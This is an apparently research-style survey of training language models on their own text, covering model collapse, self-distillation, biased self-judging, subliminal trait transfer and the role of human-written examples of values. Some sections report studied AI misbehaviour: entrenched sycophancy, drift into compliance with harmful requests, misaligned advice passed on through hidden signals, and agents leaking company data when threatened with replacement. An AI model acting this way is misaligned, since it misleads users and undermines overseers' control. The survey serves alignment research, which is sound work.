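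Their main ablation compares the first stage alone with both stages. In the first test, the original model gives an ordinary answer, the user says "Tell me more", and the trained model continues. A classifier then guesses which of the 11 characters the continuation shows. Its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect guesses, measures how well the trained model takes on its character after an out-of-character start. In the second test, GLM 4.5 Air compares pairs of answers for coherence.

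| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in character, teacher's answers only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Staying in character, both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Coherence, wins for both stages over the first alone | 77% | 75% | 88% |

The second stage clearly helped, but it also added about eight million tokens of training on the character. The same amount of further text from GLM might have helped as much. Maiya and colleagues did not vary the source of the reflections and list that as future work. GLM was also both the teacher and the coherence judge. If it favours text like its own, that bias would probably have worked against the second stage, because the first-stage models had imitated GLM most recently.

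The three models' personalities became more similar after training on the loving constitution, with the average correlation between their rankings of about 150 traits rising from 0.44 to 0.87. Training partly on their own text therefore did not keep them close to where they started. Scores on standard tests mostly changed little, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing character and to 47.4% with the loving one. The method also worked for the malicious character, so text in a model's own words can entrench a bad character as well as a good one.

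### Human demonstrations against the model's own samples

None of these experiments compares a model trained on people's demonstrations of a value with a copy trained on its own versions of them. A fair comparison would keep the prompts and the conduct fixed, have the student model reword each human answer, and check that the rewording preserved the point. The closest experiment with human-written text is about style. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) used a method called DITTO to teach models to write like a particular person from fewer than ten demonstrations.

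DITTO starts with a short round of SFT on the person's demonstrations. The model then writes several answers to each prompt, and DPO trains it to prefer the person's text to those answers. The process repeats with new samples from the updated model. In each batch, 70% of the pairs match a demonstration with the current model's text, and 20% match one with text from an earlier version. The remaining 10% match a later version's text with an earlier version's and treat the later text as better, on the assumption that the model is improving. A handful of demonstrations can produce many pairs this way.

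Sixteen people, many of them doctoral students, each provided four demonstration emails, two for each of two tasks. They then compared emails that five methods had generated for two new tasks, without knowing which method had produced each email.

| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| SFT on the demonstrations | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 51.6% |
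| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant wrote | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with the task alone | 27.3% |

DITTO won 88 of its 128 comparisons and SFT won 71 of its 128, a difference that Shaikh and colleagues report is statistically significant. DITTO also beat SFT by about 12 points when GPT-4 judged the methods on emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 authors. When the model wrote all the rejected answers at the start, instead of writing fresh ones during training, DITTO's win rate on the emails and blog posts fell from 70.1% to 57.3%.

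DITTO reverses the usual arrangement by training the model toward the person's wording and away from its own. This suits the task because the phrases that most distinguished GPT-4's emails from DITTO's were clichés such as "hope this message finds you well", and training on a model's own samples would not remove a habit that runs through all of them. The comparison also suggests that human demonstrations can be more useful than SFT makes them. SFT can only raise the probability of the person's words, while DITTO also trains the model away from habits the person does not share.

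However, the demonstrations were not purely human. Participants could start from a GPT-4 draft, and they often changed nearly half of it and kept the rest. The experiment measures whether people like how an email sounds, which is very different from measuring whether a model is honest under pressure.

DITTO would also be difficult to apply to values because it assumes that the person's answers are, on average, at least as good as anything the model writes. This is true almost by definition when the goal is to sound like that person. But if the model is already honest in nine answers out of ten, DITTO would mark nine honest answers as inferior for every dishonest one, and the most consistent difference between the person's answers and the model's would be the person's style.

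## Studies of repeated training on a model's own output

DITTO takes new samples from the model in every round but keeps comparing them with a person's own writing. In many other training schemes, a model answers questions and trains on some of its own answers without comparing them with a person's writing, and the updated model then answers the next batch.

When a model is trained repeatedly on its own output, small changes can add up. Rare answers can disappear by chance, and common answers can displace others that are just as good. A checker that has the same errors as the model that wrote the text can approve them every time, and training on text can pass on traits that don't appear in it. These effects have different causes, so fixing one may not fix another.

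### Rare answers lost by chance

Suppose one correct way of solving a problem makes up 1% of a model's answers. A sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of not containing it. If the sample doesn't contain it, a new model that copies the sample's frequencies exactly will never use the method, and neither will any later model that trains on its output.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, the best-known account of this process, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the result "model collapse". They prove that if each generation learns only from a fixed number of samples from the previous one, and learns their frequencies perfectly, eventually only one answer remains. Each answer's chance of being the one that remains equals its share at the start.

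Variety is lost even though the sampling is unbiased. If two equally good answers start with shares of 60% and 40%, the first answer's share stays at 60% when averaged over many runs of the whole process, but in any single run it drifts until it reaches 0% or 100%. Variety can be measured as the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ, which starts at 48% in this example. With M samples per round, this chance is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/M each round, so it halves in about 69 rounds with 100 samples and about 7 rounds with 10.

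Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. They trained each new generation on the previous one's continuations of every 64-token passage in the dataset, and perplexity on the real text rose. Given a passage about English church towers, the first model continued with Revival architecture, while the fifth generation wrote about translation into more than 100 languages. Later generations also wrote some text that the original model would almost never have produced, so errors were building up as variety fell.

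When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, the damage was minor. Those models also trained for ten epochs instead of five, which may account for some of the difference. The experiment also doesn't isolate loss due to chance, because the models generated text with beam search. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, which adds a second, much faster process of loss.

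### Sharpening toward the commonest answer

Sharpening makes answers that are already common more common. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, and each round squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. The first answer's probability rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69, after one round, then to 0.84 and 0.96 after the next two.

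| Round | First answer, sharpened | Chance that two answers differ, sharpened | First answer, unbiased (average) | Chance that two answers differ, unbiased, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 48% | 60% | 48.0% |
| 1 | 69% | 43% | 60% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 84% | 28% | 60% | 47.0% |
| 3 | 96% | 7% | 60% | 46.6% |

Squaring can arise in practice. Developers often sample at a "temperature" T below 1, which raises each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities. Keeping an answer only when two independent samples agree has the same effect. Both answers in the example are correct, so a perfect checker would accept them equally and would not slow the process.

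Training a model on its own text does not always sharpen its output distribution, however. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) had a model answer the same 3,000 questions in each round and then train on its answers. When the model made a single pass over exact samples, the entropy of its output stayed flat for five rounds, as expected when the average gradient is zero. In general, self-training changed the model's confidence far more than its knowledge. Selecting the training data by the model's confidence made its overconfidence worse, though that test used only one random seed.

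### How much human text is enough

Shumailov and colleagues' theory of model collapse assumes that each generation's text replaces the previous generation's. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) gives the standard reply, which is that test error can stay bounded if developers instead add each generation's text to a growing collection that still includes the original human data. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) adds that models can still degrade if they train on a fixed-size subset of that collection. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) stresses that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain conditions.

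Fresh human text helps in a different way from stored text, since it keeps pulling the model back. In September 2026, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, modelled this pull with an equation for θ, the distribution that the model learns:

rate of change of θ = τ(θ) − θ + μ(θ₀ − θ) + error.

Here τ(θ) is the distribution the model samples from after any temperature adjustment, θ₀ is the human distribution, and μ is the number of new human texts per synthetic text. At a temperature of 1, τ(θ) equals θ and the first two terms cancel. If learning is also perfect, any steady supply of human text brings the model back to the human distribution.

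At a temperature of 0.5, the squaring moves the model toward the more common answer, while the human text moves it back toward the human shares. Suppose people give the two answers 60% and 40% of the time, and a model starts from the same shares and learns perfectly. Solving the equation shows that the first answer settles at 96% with one human text for every ten synthetic ones, 75% with equal numbers, and 61% with nine human texts for every synthetic one. In this example, a small share of human data prevents total collapse but leaves most of the distortion in place.

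Marchi and colleagues' formal guarantee requires much more human text. In the two-answer example, it requires just over 25 human texts per synthetic one. If the rarest answer had a share of 1%, it would require about 40,000. These ratios are sufficient for stability, but much lower ones may also be enough. They depend more on how rare the answers worth protecting are than on the size of the dataset.

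Other theoretical work is mixed. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (November 2026) finds that collapse is avoidable in a simple statistical model even if real data shrinks to a vanishing share of the total. It covers the realistic case in which nobody can tell the new human data from the generated data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), however, cites a proof that collapse can persist when real and synthetic data are mixed. These proofs are about bell curves and regressions, so neither gives a ratio of real to synthetic data that a language-model developer could use.

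Filtering can reduce the need for human text. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on a verified subset of synthetic data performed much better than models trained on unverified data, and in some settings better than models trained on the full human-written dataset. But filtering for correctness preserves variety only if the unfiltered data includes rare correct answers.

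### Better single answers, less variety

Self-distillation can make a model's outputs less diverse even when every demonstration is correct. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) studied a version in which the student attempts each question several times. The teacher is then given one of the correct attempts in its prompt and scores the student's attempts token by token.

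They compare the best possible result of this training with that of RL. As in the derivation of SDFT, the best model under RL with a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀ is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β). Two correct answers earn the same reward R, so the ratio between them does not change. For self-distillation with a demonstration c in the teacher's prompt, the quantity to minimise is

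average over c of KL(π‖π₀(· | c)) + β · KL(π‖π₀).

Written out, this is the sum over answers of π(y) times [(1 + β) ln π(y) − average of ln π₀(y | c) − β ln π₀(y)]. At the minimum, the bracket has the same value for every answer, which gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( average over c of ln[π₀(y | c)/π₀(y)] / (1 + β) ).

The reward has gone. In its place is a measure of how much more likely the teacher finds an answer after seeing a demonstration.

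Suppose the student solves a problem by one method 60% of the time and by an equally good one 40% of the time, and that seeing either method multiplies the teacher's odds of using it by six. If the demonstrations come from the student's own correct attempts, 60% of them show the first method. With β = 0, the student's odds of using that method rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 6^(0.6 − 0.4), or about 2.15, and its share rises to 68%. Repeating the step twice, each time from the newest model and with the same factor of six, raises the share to about 80% and then 92%.

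Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested the prediction on multiple-choice science questions, using GRPO as the RL method. The last column gives the share of questions the model answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model and training | One attempt | Sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, RL | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B, RL | 62.0% | 84.0% |
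| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation improved the models' single answers, but allowing fifteen more attempts then raised the score by only about six points for each of the two models. After RL, fifteen more attempts raised it by 12 points for one model and 22 for the other. Using three demonstrations instead of one did not restore the variety lost in self-distillation.

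A second task shows why lower variety matters. A small model had to find paths through a graph where several routes, some short and some long, reached a valid target. The self-distilled model did well on graphs like those in training but used the fewest kinds of route, and it failed completely on test graphs that blocked some of the routes. Low entropy per token is a common warning sign, but it would not reliably reveal this problem. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher entropy per token than the RL models despite their lower variety.

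Shenfeld and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about SDFT, which also puts a demonstration in the teacher's prompt. They gave their models up to 128 attempts at each question and found that SDFT outperformed both SFT and the original model at every number of attempts. They took this as evidence that the model had learned new skills rather than merely narrowed its output.

The difference is partly due to the source of the demonstrations. GPT-4o wrote SDFT's chemistry demonstrations, and the rest came from existing datasets, so the method a student used most had no influence on which method appeared in the teacher's demonstrations. This removes one of the two loops in the worked example. If the demonstrations were split evenly between the two methods, the formula would leave the 60:40 ratio unchanged.

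But Nicolicioiu and colleagues also trained students on outside demonstrations for the graph task, with several levels of variety, and the students lost variety every time. Those demonstrations came from RL-trained copies of the same small model, so they were closer to the students' own output than GPT-4o's text was, but the origin of the demonstrations still can't be the whole explanation.

The choice of baseline probably matters as much. Shenfeld and colleagues did not compare SDFT with RL, and a model can solve more problems than it did before training but have less variety than RL would have given it. In *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026), for example, ordinary on-policy distillation raised the share of programming problems solved within 16 attempts from 50.4% to 54.2% on one test, but a version designed to preserve variety reached 55.2%. On competition mathematics, that version's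 lead grew from about two points with one attempt to four or five points with 8 to 16 attempts.

### Checkers that share the author's errors

Selection can also change how often a model makes a particular mistake. Suppose a model flatters the user in 30% of its answers, and a checker passes 90% of the flattering answers and 60% of the honest ones. Flattering answers then make up 39% of those that pass. If the model learns this new distribution and the process repeats, their share rises to 49% and then 59%. If the two pass rates were swapped, the share would instead fall to 22%, 16% and then 11%. If the pass rates were equal, it would stay at 30%, however many other mistakes the checker caught.

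A model that judges its own answers may well favor them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight language models rank answers to medical questions, including their own. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and all eight showed this bias. The size of the bias depends on how one measures it. One GPT model ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competing ones, yet gave them lower raw scores than the other judges did.

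Measuring a model's bias toward its own answers is difficult mainly because those answers may deserve a high rank. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes work that separates bias from quality by using tasks with verifiable answers. It also cites evidence that judges favour models from their own family and models that behave similarly. Other research links the bias to perplexity. If so, the familiarity that makes text easy for a model to learn from may also make a judge rate it too highly.

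The most direct evidence on behavioural flaws comes from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, by Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute. They trained open models to have one of four flaws, then applied seven methods that make a model agree with itself, for example by choosing its most confident answer or by having it revise a draft. In the sycophancy test, a user proposes a wrong answer to a simple arithmetic problem and asks whether it is right.

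These methods usually made the models cheat less on tests of their work and reduced the broad misbehaviour that follows training on bad advice. But they reduced sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs. Choosing the most confident answer raised sycophancy by 4.2 percentage points on average, and revising a draft raised it by 7.8. Training on a single unselected answer to each prompt lowered it by 0.7 points, so the model's own wording was not enough to entrench sycophancy.

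Africa and Mani attribute the increase in sycophancy to selection, but this doesn't explain the increase in two of their methods, which have no set of answers to choose from. One is the revision method. In the other, the model scores its single answer and trains on the answer with the score attached, which raised sycophancy by 6.0 points. In each of these methods, the flawed model judges or improves its own work. The effect was close to zero in Llama models that had already been through assistant training, but 19.8 points in the base versions.

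### Traits that the text does not mention

A checker can remove only what it can detect. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only sequences in the right format and trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, an effect they call subliminal learning.

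Harmful traits can also pass from a teacher model to student models trained on its output. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which makes a model behave badly in general, and then had it solve school maths problems. They removed every wrong answer and every sign of misalignment from its reasoning. Student models trained on the remaining output gave misaligned answers to about 8% of neutral questions, including recommendations of murder, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

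The effect depended on the teacher and student having the same starting model or closely matched ones. Traits transferred between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly have the same starting point, but generally not between other pairs of different models. Putting the same number sequences in a model's prompt did not transfer the traits, so the effect did not come from the model decoding a hidden message in the numbers.

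Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain the dependence on shared starting weights. Suppose the teacher starts from the student's weights and takes a small step v in any direction. To a first approximation, its outputs on any set of inputs then differ from the student's by Jv, where J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A student that reduces the squared difference moves in the direction JᵀJv. The inner product of this direction with v is ‖Jv‖², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any text therefore moves the student toward what the teacher learned, or at least not away from it. The argument fails if the starting weights differ, and it covers only one small step, whereas real training takes thousands.

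Part of the signal is how often each number comes first in a sequence. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced a teacher's number sequences with artificial ones that preserved these frequencies. The artificial sequences kept between 40% and 92% of the effect, depending on the trait and the model. Nobody reading the sequences one by one would notice such a difference in frequency.

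A student model can pick up a judge's trait even when it trains only on its own text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), small models wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge scored them. The judge was a copy of the student's base model with a hidden preference for one animal. In 17 of 46 combinations of student, judge, text and animals, the student's preferences moved detectably toward the judge's. The shifts were tiny, typically a few per cent in the relative probability of two animals' names, and the students' choices of animal hardly changed. When the judges favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of those tendencies did appear in the students' answers.

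These results qualify the case for a model's own phrasings, because when the model being trained rewrites a human demonstration, the writer and the student necessarily share a starting point. A model learns nothing new from exact samples of its current output. The risk comes from text written by a version that differs from the student, such as an earlier checkpoint with a fault that developers have since corrected, or a copy with a different prompt. Human text may express bad values openly, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to pass them on in this hidden way.

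### How a flawed value could entrench itself

These processes can have more effect when a model is learning a value than when it is learning maths, because a value has no answer key. Suppose a person writes an example in which an adviser tells a friend that his business plan will fail, and a developer asks a model to explain in its own words why the adviser was right. A model inclined to flatter might write that honesty is kind when the listener is ready for it. If the same model then judged this explanation, it might find it sensible and approve it. Training would make that condition part of the model's idea of honesty, and the next round of explanations would start from there.

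This argument describes a sequence that none of these experiments follows from start to finish. Self-preference in judging is well documented, and Africa and Mani showed that a flawed model can strengthen its flaw by assessing or revising its own answers. The further step, in which a model rewrites its reasons for a value and then acts on the new reasons, is conjecture.

Repeated training on a model's own output seldom strengthens a trait on its own. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, misanthropy or superstitious optimism. In each cycle, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on its predecessor's output. The traits mostly faded or stayed level, in one case for 20 cycles. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat answers, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth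 was also sensitive to small changes. In one setting, superstitious optimism grew with 24 initial examples but faded with 26, and none of ten repetitions with new random seeds reproduced the growth. When a trait grew, the text usually became incoherent, in one case turning into strings of lucky emojis.

The exception was DPO without restarts, in which each cycle continued from the latest model and trained it to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's. Traits then grew reliably over a wide range of settings, and the text often stayed coherent. This training rewards whatever distinguishes the latest model from the original, so the pressure being studied is built into the method. Roe and colleagues argue that real users could supply such pressure by consistently preferring agreeable answers.

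Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that repeated self-distillation can make safe models comply with harmful requests. They trained two such models on 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused or answered safely. The teacher saw each request with a harmless extra phrase, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", and the student learned to match the teacher without seeing the phrase. The updated student then became the next teacher. When the phrase was "Excellent" and the teacher wrote the training text, compliance with other harmful requests rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3-14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. When the phrase was the same but the student wrote the text, the two models' compliance rose to between 47% and 57%.

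Praise for refusing had a similar effect. When a simulated user thanked Qwen for its clear refusals, compliance still rose, to as much as 55%. These results are close to worst cases, because the paper reports the stage of training with the most misalignment. The cause is unclear. In the original models, the phrases lowered compliance or left it unchanged, so repeating that initial effect can't explain the damage. Still, these models lost a value while training on their own text, without any harmful instruction.

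*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) provides some evidence against steady drift. Models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts, and in 54 runs none adopted a value oriented toward deception, manipulation, power-seeking or harm. But these models changed their instructions, not their weights, and another language model identified the values in the prompts.

### Safeguards that researchers have tested

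An outside checker can remedy self-approval only if it is free of the flaw in question. Africa and Mani replaced the model's own judgement with a separate reward model, and sycophancy still increased. A reward model trained on people's preferences may share their liking for agreement. Anthropic's preference model also proved a poor guide when Kutasov and colleagues used it as a filter. For hidden traits, a checker from a different model family looks more promising, since Kim and Choi detected no transfer from such judges, though they caution that this does not prove there was none.

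In Roe and colleagues' DPO experiments, restarting from the original model mostly stopped traits from growing. In the one configuration where they did grow, they levelled off after the second cycle. However, each restart also discards any improvements that previous rounds made to the weights, so those improvements can carry over only through the training text.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues mixed random harmless prompts into the training data, and the models still became misaligned. Training on random harmless prompts alone did not cause misalignment, but training on particular harmless prompts did. The researchers found these prompts by estimating how much a training step on each one would raise the probability of unsafe answers. They suggest using the same calculation to screen prompts out, which requires a misaligned model's answers for comparison.

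The evidence for retaining human data is strongest for preventing model collapse, which the studies measure by perplexity or statistical error. They do not test whether human data can keep a model's values from drifting. In Marchi and colleagues' equation, human text pulls the model toward what people wrote, in proportion to how much of it there is. Exemplars about honesty with friends could pull answers about friendship in this way, but they might have little effect on the reasons a model gives for resisting oversight, which they don't cover.

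## How developers use human-written examples, and what these can still teach about values

In 2021, developers who wanted to change a language model's behaviour had people write answers for it to imitate. In more recent pipelines, people mostly write prompts, principles and grading criteria, and models write the answers.

### From writing answers to writing principles

*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) describes how two OpenAI researchers tried to give GPT-3 a set of values with just 80 demonstrations. They began with position statements on sensitive topics, including one that the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty. They then hired a professional writer to answer 80 questions. For the ten questions on topics where GPT-3 did badly, the writer worked from the researchers' outlines. The answer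 to "What makes a person beautiful?" explains that standards differ between people, cultures and generations. It reads like an encyclopedia entry and never uses the word "I".

Raters who did not know which model had produced an answer scored how well it matched the positions. Models trained on the 80 answers scored significantly higher than the originals in every category, and larger models benefited more. Most capability scores for the largest model stayed within 1% of the original's. As a control, Solaiman and Dennison trained other copies on 100 extracts from books and Wikipedia, not selected for any stance. The text these copies produced was less toxic than the original models' but more toxic than that of the copies trained on the 80 answers, so good prose alone helped a little and the positions expressed in the answers helped more. OpenAI wrote that it was surprised such a small dataset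 worked so well.

OpenAI used far more human writing for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for 33,000. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues note that this procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to any broader "human values".

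In 2023, it still seemed possible that a few good human answers would be enough. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples: 750 from online forums and wikiHow, 200 they wrote themselves and 50 from an existing collection. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" was that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. Crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of a same-sized model trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-generated examples.

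That result does favor human text, but the two sets differed in more than who wrote them. Zhou and colleagues chose their examples very carefully, and in a separate test, filtering forum answers for quality and style raised a smaller model's score by half a point on a six-point scale. LIMA also learned less about values than about format. Only 13 of its training examples partly or fully refused a request. The model answered 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit.

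Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports that, after collecting 27,540 human-written demonstrations, the team compared 180 of them with samples from the model they had trained on such data and found the samples "often competitive". The team then moved its annotators from writing answers to comparing pairs of them, and collected over 1.4 million comparisons. They gave two reasons for preferring comparisons. Writers vary, so a model that imitates them also learns from their worst work and is limited by the skill of the best writer. People can also recognise better answers than they could write. However, the check on 180 examples assessed the quality of the answers without testing which would train a model better, and the model had learned to write its samples from people.

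Anthropic had already stopped using people to write answers to harmful requests. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained only to be helpful. In their example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. Following human-written instructions, the model then criticises its answer and rewrites it without the harmful content. In the new answer, it calls the plan an invasion of privacy and advises against it. The researchers then trained a pretrained model on such rewrites. This model was related to the one that wrote them, but was not the same model. Next, in reinforcement learning, a model judged which of two answers better fitted a principle.

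Bai and colleagues used no human labels for harm, but people still wrote 16 principles for the revisions, a few sample critiques and 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. They also supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness.

Llama 2's developers had the model answer harmful prompts after an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", then trained it on its own answers without the instruction. Later methods use longer instructions, as in deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers give a reasoning model safety specifications, collect the reasoning it writes about them and use that reasoning for further training. The trained model should then reason in the same way without the specifications in its prompt.

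Anthropic also used text by the model to train Claude's character, according to its 2024 account (quoted in Willison 2024). Claude wrote user messages relevant to a trait, answered them and ranked its answers, while researchers closely checked how each trait changed its behaviour. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier list of principles with a document of over 35,000 tokens (Willison, *Claude's new constitution*, 2026). The document gives reasons for most of its guidance, because Anthropic thinks a model that understands the reasons will cope better with new situations. Claude uses it to write conversations, answers and rankings that can train future versions, although this text is strictly off-policy for those versions because an earlier model wrote it.

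In some of the newest pipelines, people specify the faults to look for. Lambert reports that Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2.5 this way. A judge checked the model's attempts against a list of common bugs and inserted a hint where it found one. The model then learned to continue without the hint as it would have with it. Developers also use rubrics for tasks without a single right answer. They start with general criteria for a field, which a language model adapts to each prompt. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that meet the adapted criteria.

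### Why practice is weak evidence

Cost alone could explain much of this history. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs from $1 to more than $10, while a model's label costs less than a cent. At those rates, 1.4 million comparisons would cost at least $1.4 million from people and less than $14,000 from a model. A developer would choose the model's labels even if they were somewhat worse. The timing also fits, since Lambert says that models became reliable enough to write and judge training data only with GPT-4.

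Bai and colleagues say they developed their method to scale up supervision, reduce evasive answers, make the goals of training easier to inspect and save time. They don't list better training from a model's own wording as a motive. Developers rely on on-policy data most clearly when they train models to judge answers. Llama 2's team collected new comparisons for each version of the model because a reward model becomes less accurate when the answers it scores change. Bai and colleagues similarly suspected that a preference model should be trained on answers from the model that reinforcement learning would start from.

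People are still involved in the process. Lambert reports that leading labs treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that AI labels perform comparably. This suggests that developers still find human judgement worth paying for in places where human-written prose no longer is.

### Verdict, reasons and wording

A human-written example that demonstrates a value has three parts that training can treat differently. The verdict is what the answer does or recommends. The reasons are the considerations supporting it. The wording is everything that could change while the verdict and reasons stayed the same.

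Different reasons can support the same verdicts. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by training two copies of a base model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to valuing affordable things, and the other's to valuing American things. Both copies then trained on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first tended to favour cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The earlier documents had determined how each copy generalised the preferences it learned from the conversations.

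However, a developer may want a model to keep to a verdict even if it rejects the reasons for it. In one case in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude finds evidence that the person it is working for is running a massive fraud. Anthropic recommends that Claude raise concerns or decline to continue, rather than take drastic action alone. The reasons include Claude's limited view of the situation, the chance that someone has planted the evidence, and the risk that a mistake could repeat across many conversations. Yet Anthropic also writes that it does not want Claude's safety to depend on Claude accepting its arguments for safety.

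Wording is also harder to separate from the verdict in ethics than in arithmetic. A page count is the same whether James "writes" or "pens" the letters. But telling a client that a figure "was wrong" admits an error, while saying it "has been updated" may not.

### One reply, treated three ways

Suppose a consultant has sent a client a sales forecast with a mistake in it. The client hasn't noticed. The consultant asks an AI assistant for a cover note that will slip in the right figure without drawing attention, and a person writes this exemplar:

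> No, I won't help you slip it past her. She's taking that forecast to her board on Thursday, and she'll be defending a number you know is bad. I'd ring her today, tell her the figure was wrong and that it was your mistake, and give her the right one. She may be cross. I'll help you plan the call.

The verdict is to refuse the cover note and have the consultant own up before Thursday, mainly because the client will otherwise bear the cost of someone else's mistake. The wording is blunt, brief and rather British.

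SFT on the verbatim reply keeps all three parts and weights them in the same way, because the loss depends only on how improbable each token is. Suppose the model would usually write "Call" where the person wrote "Ring", and "updated" where the person wrote "wrong". The probabilities in the table are made up.

| Word in the exemplar | Model's probability | Upward push from SFT | Probability with the exemplar in the prompt | Upward push from that teacher |
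|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| wrong | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

SFT gives a regional verb the same weight as the word that makes the advice honest. With enough varied examples, differences in word choice should partly cancel out, while the honesty the examples share is reinforced. If the model is trained on only a few dozen examples by one writer, it may learn little beyond that writer's style.

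If the model rewords the reply first, "Ring" will probably disappear, which is the purpose of rewording. But the model might write this:

> I can't help you conceal the error, but I can help you handle it professionally. You could send a short note saying that the forecast now reflects the latest figures and offering to answer questions.

This version opens with a refusal and then supplies the cover note. It also replaces concern for the client with concern for professionalism. A classifier that detects refusals would probably accept it. The model could equally write a faithful version that puts the client's board meeting, the admission and the offer of help in its usual phrasing, and training on that would keep everything that matters. A developer can at least read the rewrites and throw out the bad ones.

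In the last treatment, the exemplar goes into a teacher's prompt, as in SDFT, and the student answers the request without seeing it. If the student starts to draft the cover note, the teacher can lower the probability of continuing. The final columns of the table show the effect when the student reaches a similar point in its own answer, using the forward KL that worked best for SDFT. This teacher treats "wrong" as important and "Ring" as incidental, so training moves the student toward the admission and barely changes its choice of verb.

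A weaker teacher might raise the probability of "wrong" only from 0.05 to 0.08, so the exemplar would teach almost nothing. The developer might not notice, because the supervision consists of thousands of probabilities rather than a rewritten reply they could read. The student might also learn to invent a board meeting if the exemplar mentions one and the consultant's request does not.

### Principles, with the model writing the answers

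People could write principles instead of exemplars. A principle can apply to situations its author never imagined, and people can read and argue about a list of principles. But nobody can grasp the combined effect of tens of thousands of preference labels, as Bai and colleagues point out. When their models became preachy, they could rewrite the principles.

Li and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that explaining values to a model helps. They tested how often agents did something harmful, such as leaking company data, after discovering that they might be replaced. Training on documents about a set of principles, followed by ordinary demonstrations, reduced the rate from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Demonstrations with written reasoning, modelled on the first stage of deliberative alignment, reduced it only to 48% in Qwen2.5 and 14% in Qwen3. Neither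 the documents nor the ordinary demonstrations alone came close to the combined result, so principles did not replace examples. With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, the rate in Qwen3 fell almost to zero without the documents.

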